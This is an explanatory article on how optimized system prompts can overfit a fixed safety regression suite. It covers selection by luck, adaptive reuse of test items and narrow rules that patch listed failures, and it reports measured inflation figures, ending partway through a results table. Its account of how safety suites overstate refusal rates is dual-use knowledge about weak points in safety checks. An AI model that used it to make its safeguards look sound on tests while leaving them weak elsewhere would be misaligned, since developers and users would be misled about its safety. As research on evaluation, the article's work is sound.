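# Overfitting of optimized prompts to a fixed safety test suite

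## What is a safety regression suite, and how does prompt optimization use it?

A safety regression suite is a fixed list of harmful requests that an AI system must keep refusing. Its developer reruns the list after every change to the system. Many of those changes are to the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the user's first message. Programs called prompt optimizers can now search for better system prompts automatically, and may score dozens of versions on the same list. The winning version may then be overfitted, meaning that it refuses the listed requests more reliably than it refuses other requests for the same harms.

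A system prompt changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. For example, the safety prompt in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tells the model to decide first whether a request is safe, and then to refuse help with violence, weapons, hacking, fraud and several other harms, even when the user presents the request as fiction or role-play. Small edits to a system prompt can have unintended effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, although it involved a hand-written edit and coding quality rather than safety. Anthropic added a line to its coding agent's system prompt to cap the length of replies. Weeks of internal tests showed no regression. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the line four days after its release.

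In software testing, a "regression" occurs when something that used to work stops working. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes regression tests from capability tests by their expected scores. A capability test should start with a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement, while a regression test should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop signals a fault. The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though this advice is for agent tests in general, not specifically for safety suites.

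Safety suites can be much larger. The one in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models, has 3,867 base requests and 7,300 attack variants. Its builders froze all 11,167 cases before any model answered, so that every model received the same text. They left out jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) that adapt to the model's replies, because those can't be frozen in advance.

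Two numbers usually summarize a run. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the system declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that achieve their aim, so lower is safer. An automatic judge, usually another language model, marks each answer. *The Safety Operator* (2026) has the judge mark each answer several times and uses the majority verdict. The two rates need not add to 100%, since a model can also give a vague or useless reply. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), the agent DrugAgent explicitly refused only 8.7% of harmful requests on average, yet the attack success rate was 1.3%. Developers also need harmless requests in the test, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

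### One round of the search

Every prompt optimizer starts from a seed prompt, often written by a person. It proposes a changed version, scores it on some examples, keeps it if the score is good enough, and repeats until the budget runs out. Any version along the way is called a candidate prompt. Two widely known optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, organize this loop differently.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, split the training examples in two before the search begins. The feedback set supplies failures to learn from. The selection set, which they call the Pareto set, supplies the scores that decide which prompt wins. After scoring the seed prompt on the selection set, GEPA goes through the following steps again and again:

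1. It picks a parent from the pool of candidates. Only candidates with the top score on at least one selection item are eligible, and those that lead on many items have a higher chance.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and records the answers, the scores and any written comments from the scorer.
3. A language model reads the current prompt together with this record, looks for the instructions that caused the failures, and writes a revised prompt.
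4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same small batch and drops it if the average score has not improved.
5. If the average has improved, the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every item in the selection set.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. Suppose a model using one candidate wrote a phishing email because the user described it as staff training. The model in step 3 might add a rule against phishing text under any pretext or a much narrower rule about staff training, and either would fix that failure.

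MIPROv2 prepares a fixed set of instructions and worked examples, then searches for the best combination of them. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method as MIPRO in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It first runs training inputs through the system and saves the successful runs as worked examples. A language model then drafts the instructions from summaries of the data and the program. During the search, the optimizer tries a combination on a small random batch, updates a statistical model that predicts which combinations will score well, and uses the prediction to choose the next one. At regular intervals it scores the current leaders on the full set, and at the end it returns the best of those. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, also describe MIPROv2 as a search over a fixed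 set of instructions, scored on a validation set, which is another name for a selection set.

GEPA keeps revising its prompts in response to failures, while MIPROv2 uses scores only to choose among existing texts. Both programs score many candidates on the same items. Agrawal and colleagues note that most of GEPA's budget goes to scoring on the selection set.

The evidence for GEPA, a prompt optimizer, comes from six ordinary tasks, including mathematics, following instructions and answering questions from several documents. None of them is a list of harmful requests to refuse. The task closest to safety requires a system to get help from an outside model without leaking the user's private details. On that task, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on separate test items from 78.57 to 94.47.

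### Where the suite enters

A developer can connect a safety suite to this loop at three points. It can supply feedback by showing the model that writes new candidates which requests got through. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a file system. It edits the agent's harness, which is everything around the model that can be changed without retraining: the system prompt, a bank of rules, a memory and the tool permissions. After each unsafe run, a language model identifies what went wrong and which of these four parts was responsible, then proposes an edit to that part.

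The suite can also be part of the score used to select prompts. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) rank candidate prompts by task performance minus a penalty for each limit the developer has set, for instance on unsafe answers or on refusals of harmless requests. Each penalty is a weight multiplied by the difference between the measured rate and the permitted rate. The weight grows while the leading candidates exceed the limit and shrinks once they fall below it. Dong and colleagues prefer this to fixed weights because retuning fixed weights often replaces one violation with another. They also pass the violations and current weights to the model that rewrites the prompt, so the same tests are used for both feedback and scoring. They note that meeting every limit on their evaluation items does not guarantee the same rates on the whole population of requests.

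The remaining option is a pass/fail gate. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, optimize the prompt of a guardrail, a separate model that blocks or admits each message. They compute an upper confidence bound on the share of attacks that a candidate prompt misses, and discard the candidate if the bound exceeds a chosen limit. From the remaining prompts, they choose the one that admits the most harmless messages. The bound matters when the suite is small, because a prompt that misses none of 50 attacks could, at 95% confidence, still miss almost 6% of attacks from the same source. Even that figure assumes that the prompt wasn't chosen for its score on those 50. Jawad and colleagues observe that GEPA and MIPROv2 maximize an average and enforce no safety limit, so developers who want a gate have to add one.

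A gate can also compare a candidate with its parent. *Masked Erosion* (2026) runs each revised harness and its parent on the same batch of tasks, then accepts or rejects the revision. Either way, the gate decides which candidates stay in the search, even if it never ranks them or reports their failures.

Some systems use all three connections. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives records of successful attacks to the model that writes the next harness. It runs candidates through a series of increasingly large tests and drops those that do clearly worse than an undefended agent. It then returns the candidate with the best combined result on attack success and ordinary usefulness.

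### Feedback, selection and held-out sets

The meaning of a score depends on how the search used the test items. Items in the feedback set influenced the wording of the candidate prompts, and items in the selection set determined which candidate was kept, either by ranking or by a pass-or-fail check. Items in a held-out set were used for neither purpose. A suite that the developer reruns after every change, and that a new prompt must pass, is therefore a selection set.

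Hu and Tang keep the three sets separate in their main study, which uses ordinary classification and arithmetic tasks. The prompt writer sees failures from a pool of 256 items, scores on a different set of 16, 64 or 256 items determine which prompts are kept, and another 600 items are used only to measure the result. Terms vary between authors. Jawad and colleagues divide their data into parts for writing, certifying and final testing. They describe the certification part as held out, but it is a selection set because its scores determine the winning prompt. In *Masked Erosion*, no gate uses the final set. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists held-out regression suites among the things that self-modifying harnesses still need.

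The same tasks can safely be used for both feedback and selection when they are the only tasks the result has to handle. Agrawal and colleagues also use GEPA to write fast code for computer chips, where this is the case, so they deliberately put the same tasks in both sets to let GEPA "overfit" them. This isn't safe with a safety suite, because its requests are only a sample of what users and attackers will send.

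### Four levels of newness

A held-out request can differ from the suite in several ways, and a drop in the refusal rate means something different in each case.

The smallest step is to test on new items from the same source, meaning the same authors, dataset or generating procedure. For example, *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled safety prompts from seven collections, removed near-duplicates, and set aside about 2,000 prompts as a test set balanced across the sources. Removing near-duplicates matters because changing one word in a request hardly makes it new.

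Paraphrases keep the harm of a listed request but change its wording. Li and colleagues warn that a search can produce rules keyed to filenames or recurring attack phrases, and that these rules stop helping once the files are renamed or the phrases reworded. Rerunning the same tests does not expose the problem, because the filenames and phrases are the same each time.

A stronger test uses new attack families. An attack family is a group of attacks that share one technique, such as role-play or translation into another language. If the suite contains direct requests and role-play, a translated request tests whether the prompt's rules also work against a technique that the search didn't include. The second test set in *Chain of Risk* comes from four other benchmarks. Its results are harder to interpret because a lower score could come from differences in topic, wording or technique between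 it and the first pool.

Agentic variants restate a harmful request as a task for a system with tools. For example, a request for the text of a phishing email becomes a request to find the staff addresses and send the email. Qu and colleagues name AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench as test collections for this kind of harmful behaviour.

These levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty. A prompt with a rule about one narrow subject may handle every paraphrase of a listed request but fail on fresh items about other subjects, while a prompt with a rule tied to a stock phrase may handle the fresh items but fail on the paraphrases. Only fresh items involve no distribution shift, meaning they are the same kind of request as those in the suite. If the score falls on them by more than chance allows, a new style or setting can't be the reason.

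### Inflation, overstatement and the seed prompt

Hu and Tang define two quantities that turn this into arithmetic. Write S(p) for the score of prompt p on the selection set and F(p) for its score on fresh items from the same source, with higher scores better. For a safety suite the score is the refusal rate. Then

inflation of p = S(p) − F(p).

Let p₀ be the seed prompt and p₁ the optimized one. The overstatement of the gain is the improvement on the selection set minus the improvement on held-out items:

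overstatement = [S(p₁) − S(p₀)] − [F(p₁) − F(p₀)].

Rearranged, this is the inflation of the optimized prompt minus the inflation of the seed. A short suite may happen to be easier or harder than its source, which gives even the unoptimized seed prompt some inflation. The subtraction removes this effect. On ordinary classification tasks with 16 selection items, Hu and Tang measured overstatements of up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

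The same comparison works at the other levels of newness, with the new requests in place of the fresh ones, and there it is even more necessary. Suppose that an optimized prompt refuses every request in the suite and far fewer requests in a new attack style. That gap alone does not show overfitting, because the new attacks may simply be harder and the seed prompt may do just as badly on them. The test is whether the gain over the seed shrinks. The following figures are invented to show the calculation:

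| | Suite of 50 requests | Fresh items, same source | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 40/50 (80%) | 78% | 60% |
| Optimized prompt | 50/50 (100%) | 88% | 62% |
| Gain | 20 points | 10 points | 2 points |

The suite inflates the seed's score by 2 points and the optimized prompt's by 12, so it overstates the gain by 10. On new attacks, the optimized prompt scores 38 points lower than on the suite. The seed scores 20 points lower on them, which reflects how hard they are. The other 18 points are improvement that did not carry over to new attacks. Ten of those points are lost even on fresh items of the familiar kind, and 8 more are lost when the attack style changes, perhaps because the new rules fit only the styles in the suite.

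If the seed prompt had refused 42% of the new attacks instead of 60%, the optimized prompt's 62% would have been a gain of 20 points, and the whole improvement would have carried over. But if the seed prompt had already refused 98% of them, no prompt could have gained more than 2 points, so a small gain would have been weak evidence of overfitting.

In published results, the apparent benefit of a harness or a search depends heavily on the comparison used. Qu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 34.6% for an agent with no defence and 5.5% for their final harness on Agent-SafetyBench, which also supplied the tasks for their search. Their seed harness had already lowered the rate to 8.6%, so the search accounts for only 3.1 points of the 29.1-percentage-point reduction. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), the full harness lowered the success rate of prompt injection attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex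 from 18.0% to 10.0%. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The success rate of plainly harmful requests rose from 0.0% to 3.3%, which the researchers could detect only because they had also scored the model without any harness.

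## Why can the winning prompt score better than it behaves?

The prompt that wins a search can look safer on the suite than it is elsewhere for three reasons. It may have scored well on the suite's requests by chance. The search may have used earlier results on those requests to write it, so they no longer provide an independent check. Its text may contain rules that work for those requests but few others. Researchers have studied these effects mostly on ordinary tasks, such as classifying questions and solving puzzles, so the examples with harmful requests use invented figures.

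### Selection by luck

Suppose that every candidate prompt truly refuses 90% of the harmful requests it might meet, and that the suite contains 50 of them. One candidate refuses all 50 with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If an optimizer tries 500 candidates whose results are independent, the probability that at least one refuses all 50 is

1 − (1 − 0.9^50)^500 ≈ 92%.

The developer would then deploy a prompt that has a perfect score but fails on one harmful request in ten. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

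In a real search, the candidates differ in quality, and the suite helps find the better ones. Suppose that 10 of the 500 candidates truly refuse 98% of requests and the other 490 refuse 90%. Each of the better prompts has a 36% chance of a perfect score, so on average 3.6 of them get one, along with 2.5 of the weaker prompts. A perfect scorer picked at random therefore has about a 41% chance of being one of the weaker prompts. The average true refusal rate among the perfect scorers is about 95%, which is above the pool's 90% but below their 100% score on the suite.

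A perfect score can't overstate a prompt's pass rate by more than its true failure rate, so luck adds few points when every candidate is already close to perfect, though those points can still matter. A prompt that fails on 2% of harmful requests lets through twenty times as many as one that fails on 0.1%, and a test of 50 requests often won't distinguish the two.

A confidence bound can account for the number of candidates if the developer wrote all of them before seeing any scores. The earlier bound of almost 6% (5.8%) after 50 perfect results allows a 5% chance of error for one prompt fixed in advance. With 500 prompts, the usual correction divides that 5% by 500, and solving (1 − f)^50 = 0.0001 gives an upper bound of 16.8% on the failure rate f. To bring the bound back to 5.8%, the winner would have to refuse every request in a suite of 154. The required suite size grows only with the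 logarithm of the number of candidates, so testing many prompts is practical as long as nobody writes new ones after seeing scores.

Most candidates are rewrites of one another, so their results are correlated. If the 500 candidates form 50 families of ten whose members answer every request the same way, the search has only 50 independent tries, and the chance of at least one perfect score falls from 92% to 23%. If all 500 candidates answer identically, it falls to 0.5%. The 16.8% bound remains valid in each case but is wider than necessary.

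*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports this effect for image classifiers, whose predictions are so similar that a reused test set stays informative for longer. Two models that are 85% similar can still differ by up to 15 percentage points in accuracy, so similarity leaves room for real progress.

### A formula for the winner's curse

Hu and Tang model the winner's curse in a simple search loop. A language model writes K rewrites of the current prompt, and the program scores them on the selection set. The best rewrite replaces the current prompt if its score is higher. In the model, the measured gain of each rewrite has three parts:

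measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error.

The shared error is the same for every rewrite in a round, because all of them are compared with the same current prompt on the same items. For example, if the current prompt happened to do badly on those items, every rewrite looks like an improvement. The individual error is chance variation specific to each rewrite. The model assumes that all three parts follow normal distributions and that the selection items are fresh.

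Write s for the standard deviation of the true gains within a round, e for that of the individual errors, and σ = √(s² + e²) for the two combined. On average, the best-scoring rewrite overstates its gain by

(1 − s²/σ²) × σ × κ + E[c].

Here κ is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for sixteen. σκ is therefore the winner's average lead over the mean score of its round. A fraction s²/σ² of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. E[c] is the average shared error, which is zero on a fresh selection set.

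As an example, take four rewrites whose true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points. Sixteen times as many items reduce the individual error to a quarter:

| | 16 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| Individual error, e | 6 points | 1.5 points |
| Winner's measured lead | 6.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Real part of the lead | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Overstatement | 5.5 points | 0.7 points |

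With the larger set, the reported gain is smaller and the winning prompt is better. Correlation affects the formula through e, because similar rewrites have similar luck, which leaves the search less to exploit. In Hu and Tang's runs on question classification, banking queries and arithmetic, individual errors made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain. Tests of agents may be noisier, because an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. If that randomness differs between candidates, the model predicts a larger overstatement.

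To check the formula, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 further items and measured how much of the winner's lead was real. The formula's prediction was off by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites.

### Why accepted changes are more biased

The formula describes the best-scoring rewrite whether or not the search keeps it. A search keeps only rewrites that seem to improve on the current prompt, and this filter raises the bias when most rewrites do harm. Suppose a rewrite is truly 6 points worse than the current prompt, and the noise in its measured gain averages zero with a standard deviation of 6 points. The search accepts such a rewrite only when the noise exceeds 6 points, which happens 16% of the time. Among accepted rewrites, the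 noise averages 1.53 standard deviations, or about 9 points, so they appear to gain about 3 points but actually lose 6.

Harmful rewrites are common. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence seed prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they started from. Using a stronger model to generate the rewrites made little difference to these figures.

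A search that draws fresh items every round can therefore make a prompt steadily worse while its log shows only gains. Suppose every rewrite is 2 points worse than its parent, the search tries four rewrites per round, and there is no shared error. With individual errors of 6 points, at least one rewrite looks like an improvement in 84% of rounds, and the prompt loses an average of 1.7 points per round. With individual errors of 1.5 points, the average loss is 0.6 points. Hu and Tang saw a decline on the banking task in exploratory runs with a small selection set, but it did not recur in their pre-registered study. This calculation does not apply to either set of runs, because both reused their selection items.

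One response is to accept a rewrite only if its score improves by more than a set threshold. If the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single round is −μe²/s², where μ is the average true gain of a rewrite. For rewrites that lose 5 points on average, with s at 3 points, the threshold is 20 points when e is 6 and 1.25 points when e is 1.5. A search using the smaller set should therefore reject almost every rewrite. However, over complete searches, acceptance rules based on this reasoning did not beat the simple rule of keeping any rewrite that scores higher.

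### Rewriting in response to the same results

The correction for 500 candidates works only if the suite had no influence on the candidates' text. Prompt optimizers break this condition by design. GEPA, for example, uses scores on the selection set to choose which prompt to revise, so the text of each new candidate depends on the items in that set even if the model writing it is never shown them.

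*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of false promotions, which are accepted changes that bring no real improvement. Within-round selection favours the luckiest candidate. Repeated testing makes at least one error more likely with each round. Adaptive dependence arises because later candidates respond to earlier results on the same items. The first two would cause errors even with fresh items every time, and standard corrections handle them by adjusting for the number of tests. Adaptive dependence comes only from reusing items, and that adjustment does not remove it.

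Suppose a search tests 20 candidate prompts, one per round, and one of them refuses all 50 requests in the suite. If the developer wrote all 20 in advance, the corrected upper bound on that prompt's failure rate is 11.3%. If the search instead writes each candidate after learning which earlier ones it accepted, 20 rounds of these decisions could lead to about a million different candidates. The search tests only 20 of them, but the suite's results determine which 20, so a valid correction has to cover every candidate the search might have tested. This raises the bound to 28.6%.

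More detailed feedback makes the problem much worse. If the model writing the prompts is shown which of the 50 requests got through, one round has 2^50 possible outcomes. The bound for the next candidate is then 53%, even if it refuses everything in the suite. These are worst-case figures because they allow for a search in which every response to the suite's results happens to exploit the suite's peculiarities. Sun and colleagues use this kind of counting in REUSE, a procedure that limits the search's feedback to which changes were accepted.

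Ordinary searches usually do less damage than the worst case allows. Sun and colleagues also tested a standard correction that ignores adaptive dependence, and it accepted no harmful changes in 60 searches for a better forest-type classifier. However, the conditions were favourable because the evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 items and the model proposing changes got its feedback from separate data.

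Public benchmarks have also held up well under repeated use. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. A separate analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions found little substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards. These findings are reassuring about reusing test sets in general, but they are weak evidence about a suite of 50 requests, because image benchmarks contain thousands of items and their users do not normally rewrite a model to fix one listed failure.

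### Lock-in

Reusing the selection set can also make a search reject real improvements, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose luck on the selection set added 8 points to the current prompt's score. A new candidate is truly 3 points better but has average luck, so it scores 5 points lower and the search rejects it. Later candidates can replace the lucky prompt only if they are much better or similarly lucky. This lets fewer harmful changes through, but it may also preserve a mediocre prompt.

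A prompt can easily reach a perfect score on a safety suite. Once the current prompt refuses all 50 requests, no candidate can score higher, so a search that requires a higher score will never replace it. A search that accepts ties can keep switching between prompts with perfect scores, but their scores don't show which is safest.

The evidence for lock-in is suggestive. Using a selection set of 16 items, Hu and Tang measured how much the scores of accepted rewrites were overstated and compared this with the predictions of their fresh-items model. In the first round, where the model should apply, the overstatement was 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. For rewrites accepted later, against a prompt that had already won on the same items, it was 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. This gap in later rounds also appeared with 64 and 256 items. The pattern would arise if the current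 prompt's lucky score made it harder to beat, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

It is less clear whether lock-in blocks real improvements. In exploratory runs, the share of rewrites that scored higher on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that scored higher on held-out items fell only to 16%, so the search might have been rejecting good prompts. But most of those apparent gains were under 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero on 600 items. Drawing a new selection set each round avoids lock-in, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with three runs, it did not raise the final gain.

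### Rules that fit only the listed requests

Luck can inflate the score of a prompt whose rules are all perfectly general. A separate problem arises when the optimizer turns particular failures into particular rules. The phishing email described as staff training, for example, could lead to either of these invented clauses:

- Narrow: "If the user says that a phishing email is for staff training, refuse."
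- General: "Refuse to write phishing emails, whatever reason the user offers."

Only the general clause covers a user who wants the email for a novel. But both clauses earn the same point on the suite, and the general one may lose points if it also blocks harmless questions, such as how to recognize a phishing email.

This kind of inflation does not depend on chance. A prompt might refuse 45 of the suite's 50 requests and 90% of harmful requests in general. Five narrow clauses, one for each failure, could raise its score to 50 out of 50 without changing its behaviour on any other request. Worked examples can have the same effect if the optimizer copies requests from the suite into the prompt with the correct refusals. Separate feedback and selection sets offer some protection, because a clause that fits one feedback item does not raise the selection score unless the selection set contains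 a similar request.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, argue that prompts tend to grow longer and narrower together as a search goes on. They call the combination representational inefficiency and define it as

number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules).

A token is a word or part of a word. A rule's scope measures, from 0 to 1, how relevant the rule is to the inputs the prompt should handle. One of their examples is a prompt for counting objects. "List each item before counting" has wide scope, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has narrow scope.

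The definition needs care in safety work because a developer may well want to keep a low-scope rule, such as one about nerve agents, which is relevant to very few requests. A rule is worrying when it covers only a fraction of the harm it is meant to prevent.

### How TextReg restrains prompt growth

TextReg is a regularizer, which means that it adds pressure towards simpler solutions to a search that would otherwise pursue only the score. It can't compute the scope of a rule directly, so it relies on a language model's judgement at three points in each round:

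1. Before the rewrite, a language model sorts each suggested correction into general rules, patches for a single case, and changes of style. It keeps only the general rules. To help it decide, TextReg stores the rules it has accepted so far and counts how often each one has come up again.
2. After the rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, it asks for compression. If a language model judges that the rules have become narrower, it asks for broader ones.
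3. The model writing the next version receives these requests together with the corrections for the task. If the two conflict and no wording satisfies both, the task correction wins.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on ordinary reasoning tasks. They optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five or seven. They also optimized a prompt on school mathematics problems and tested it on two other arithmetic collections. The comparison included TextGrad and REVOLVE, two optimizers that rewrite prompts from written feedback without such restraints. On the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two puzzle types and two models, the results after 12 rounds were:

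| | Prompt length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41 tokens | 42.0% |
| TextGrad | 351 tokens | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE | 131 tokens | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 160 tokens | 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompt grew to more than eight times its original length and did slightly worse on the harder puzzles than the starting prompt. On new puzzles of the familiar three-object kind, TextGrad raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2% on one type and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. TextReg scored lower on these, at 91.5% and 86.0%, but did better than TextGrad on the harder puzzles. TextReg's benefit was small in the arithmetic tests, at less than 1 point for three of the four models.

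Part of TextReg's advantage over TextGrad seems to come from making about twice as many calls to the prompt-writing model. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad an equal number of calls, it closed much of the gap but stayed behind on all four harder puzzle sets. Adding a simple length penalty to TextGrad helped less. REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's and did worse, so length alone can't explain the difference. Fu and colleagues did not measure the scope of the rules directly, so the evidence that narrow rules caused the losses is indirect.

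None of these tests involved harmful requests. TextReg could backfire on a safety suite because it tends to discard a correction that comes up only once, unless the correction looks general. A rare but serious harm might appear only once in the feedback set and still need its own rule.

### Can a short prompt overfit?

A natural objection is that a prompt is too short to memorize a test. A system prompt may have a few hundred words, while a neural network has billions of adjustable numbers. Bertran and colleagues provide the best experimental support for this view. They had AI agents search for good machine-learning models on eight datasets, using a validation set. A language model then compressed the strategy behind each improvement into a message of at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that message and the training data. The fresh agent's result came within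 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

They then encouraged overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents given 128-token messages failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, because messages that short could convey real improvements but not advantages specific to the validation set.

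This result supports short prompts, but it doesn't show that optimized system prompts avoid overfitting. The fresh agent had to rebuild a model without the validation data, whereas a system prompt's narrow rules stay in place wherever it is used. Optimized prompts can also be long. Two that Hu and Tang obtained from GEPA had 755 and 2,151 words.

More importantly, a prompt can win by luck without any memorization. The 500 candidates in the first example could all be 20 words long, and the chance of an undeserved perfect score would still be 92%. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, the model was told to keep each instruction under 120 words and was shown failures only from a separate feedback set. The final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items.

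Generalization bounds make the argument about length precise. Such a bound limits how far a prompt's score on a sample can differ from its score on everything the sample came from. The simplest version counts all possible prompts. If a prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, and the test has n items, then with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

√[((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

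Unlike the correction for 500 candidates, this covers every prompt that a search could write, so it still holds when the search reuses the same items adaptively. But with 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the limit for 50 items is 196 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 19,000 items.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that the dependence on length is real in the worst case, not just a product of pessimistic mathematics. For a test of 50 items and the same vocabulary, their theorem implies that a prompt of 19 tokens can be enough to succeed on the whole test and fail on at least 90% of the source. The proof uses a language model built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that real models behave this way, but it does show that no guarantee can rest on a prompt's brevity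 alone when the suite is this small.

Better guarantees are possible because optimizers do not write random strings. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, replace the count of possible prompts with a measure of how surprising the chosen one is. A language model assigns a probability P to the text of the prompt, without using the items that will test it. A short, natural instruction gets a relatively high probability, and a long list of odd exceptions gets a tiny one. For a prompt that makes no errors on m items, the bound on its true error rate is

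2 × [−ln P + ln(2√m/δ)] / m.

If the prompt makes some errors, the bound is higher. Madras and colleagues tried the approach on an ordinary classification task, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled online comments as hate speech or not. An automatic prompt search that minimized the bound instead of the training error produced "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question with the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1% and a bound above 100%, which is useless. As the theory predicts, the prompt with the lower bound had the lower test error, although the differences in test error were within the margin of uncertainty.

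The same formula shows how large a safety suite would need to be. For a prompt as predictable as "Is this hate speech?", 50 correct answers out of 50 would give an upper bound of 92% on the error rate at 95% confidence, and 1,000 out of 1,000 would give 4.9%. For the 30-word question, 1,000 correct answers would give 18%. If longer prompts were as predictable per word as that question, a 755-word prompt would need about 84,000 refusals with no failures to reach 5%. Even then, the guarantee would cover only new requests from the same source as the suite, and an attacker can use a different style.

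## How large is the overstatement in measured optimization runs?

Several research groups have scored optimized prompts both on the items used to select them and on items the search never used. The tasks were classification, mathematics, question answering and research, and none tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. When the selection set had 16 to 30 items, scores on it often overstated the improvement by 10 points or more, and some prompts that seemed much better were no better on the unused items. With 256 items, the overstatement was usually below 5 points.

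### Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang made the most careful measurements. They had two small Qwen2.5 models (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, and kept each rewrite that scored higher on the selection set. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Before the first run, they wrote down five hypotheses and how they would test them. They ran each condition eight times and scored the results on 600 held-out items.

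| | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the selection score with 16 items rose by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

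Across the four settings with 16 items, scores were inflated by an average of 7.6 points more than the seed prompt's score in the first three rounds and 13.6 points more in the last ten, so they became less trustworthy as the search went on. With 256 items, this average rose only from 0.0 to 1.7 points.

The hypothesis that inflation would shrink with a larger selection set had the most support, although the reduction on Banking77 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Hu and Tang also expected larger sets to produce better prompts, and they did on TREC with both models, but not detectably on GSM8K. The other three hypotheses, which concerned the decline on Banking77 and two stricter acceptance rules, failed. The evidence that small selection sets give misleading scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce worse prompts.

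Hu and Tang disclose several flaws and departures from their plan, none of which seems to matter much. For example, they found 12 TREC questions that appeared in both the held-out set and the pool that supplied the other sets. Removing them changed the main comparisons by no more than 0.2 points.

A deployed system prompt is usually decent already, so it has less room for real improvement than a one-sentence seed, and luck makes up more of any apparent gain. Hu and Tang therefore also had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, start from a competent instruction. With 16 selection items, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the selection scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, which makes the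 formal tests exploratory, but both halves showed effects in the same direction.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then ran the two optimizers with Qwen3.5-4B doing the task and a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, writing the prompts. The table shows the average gain over the seed prompt across five runs, in points. GEPA was limited to 1,000 scored answers per run.

| | Selection gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Selection gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
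|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
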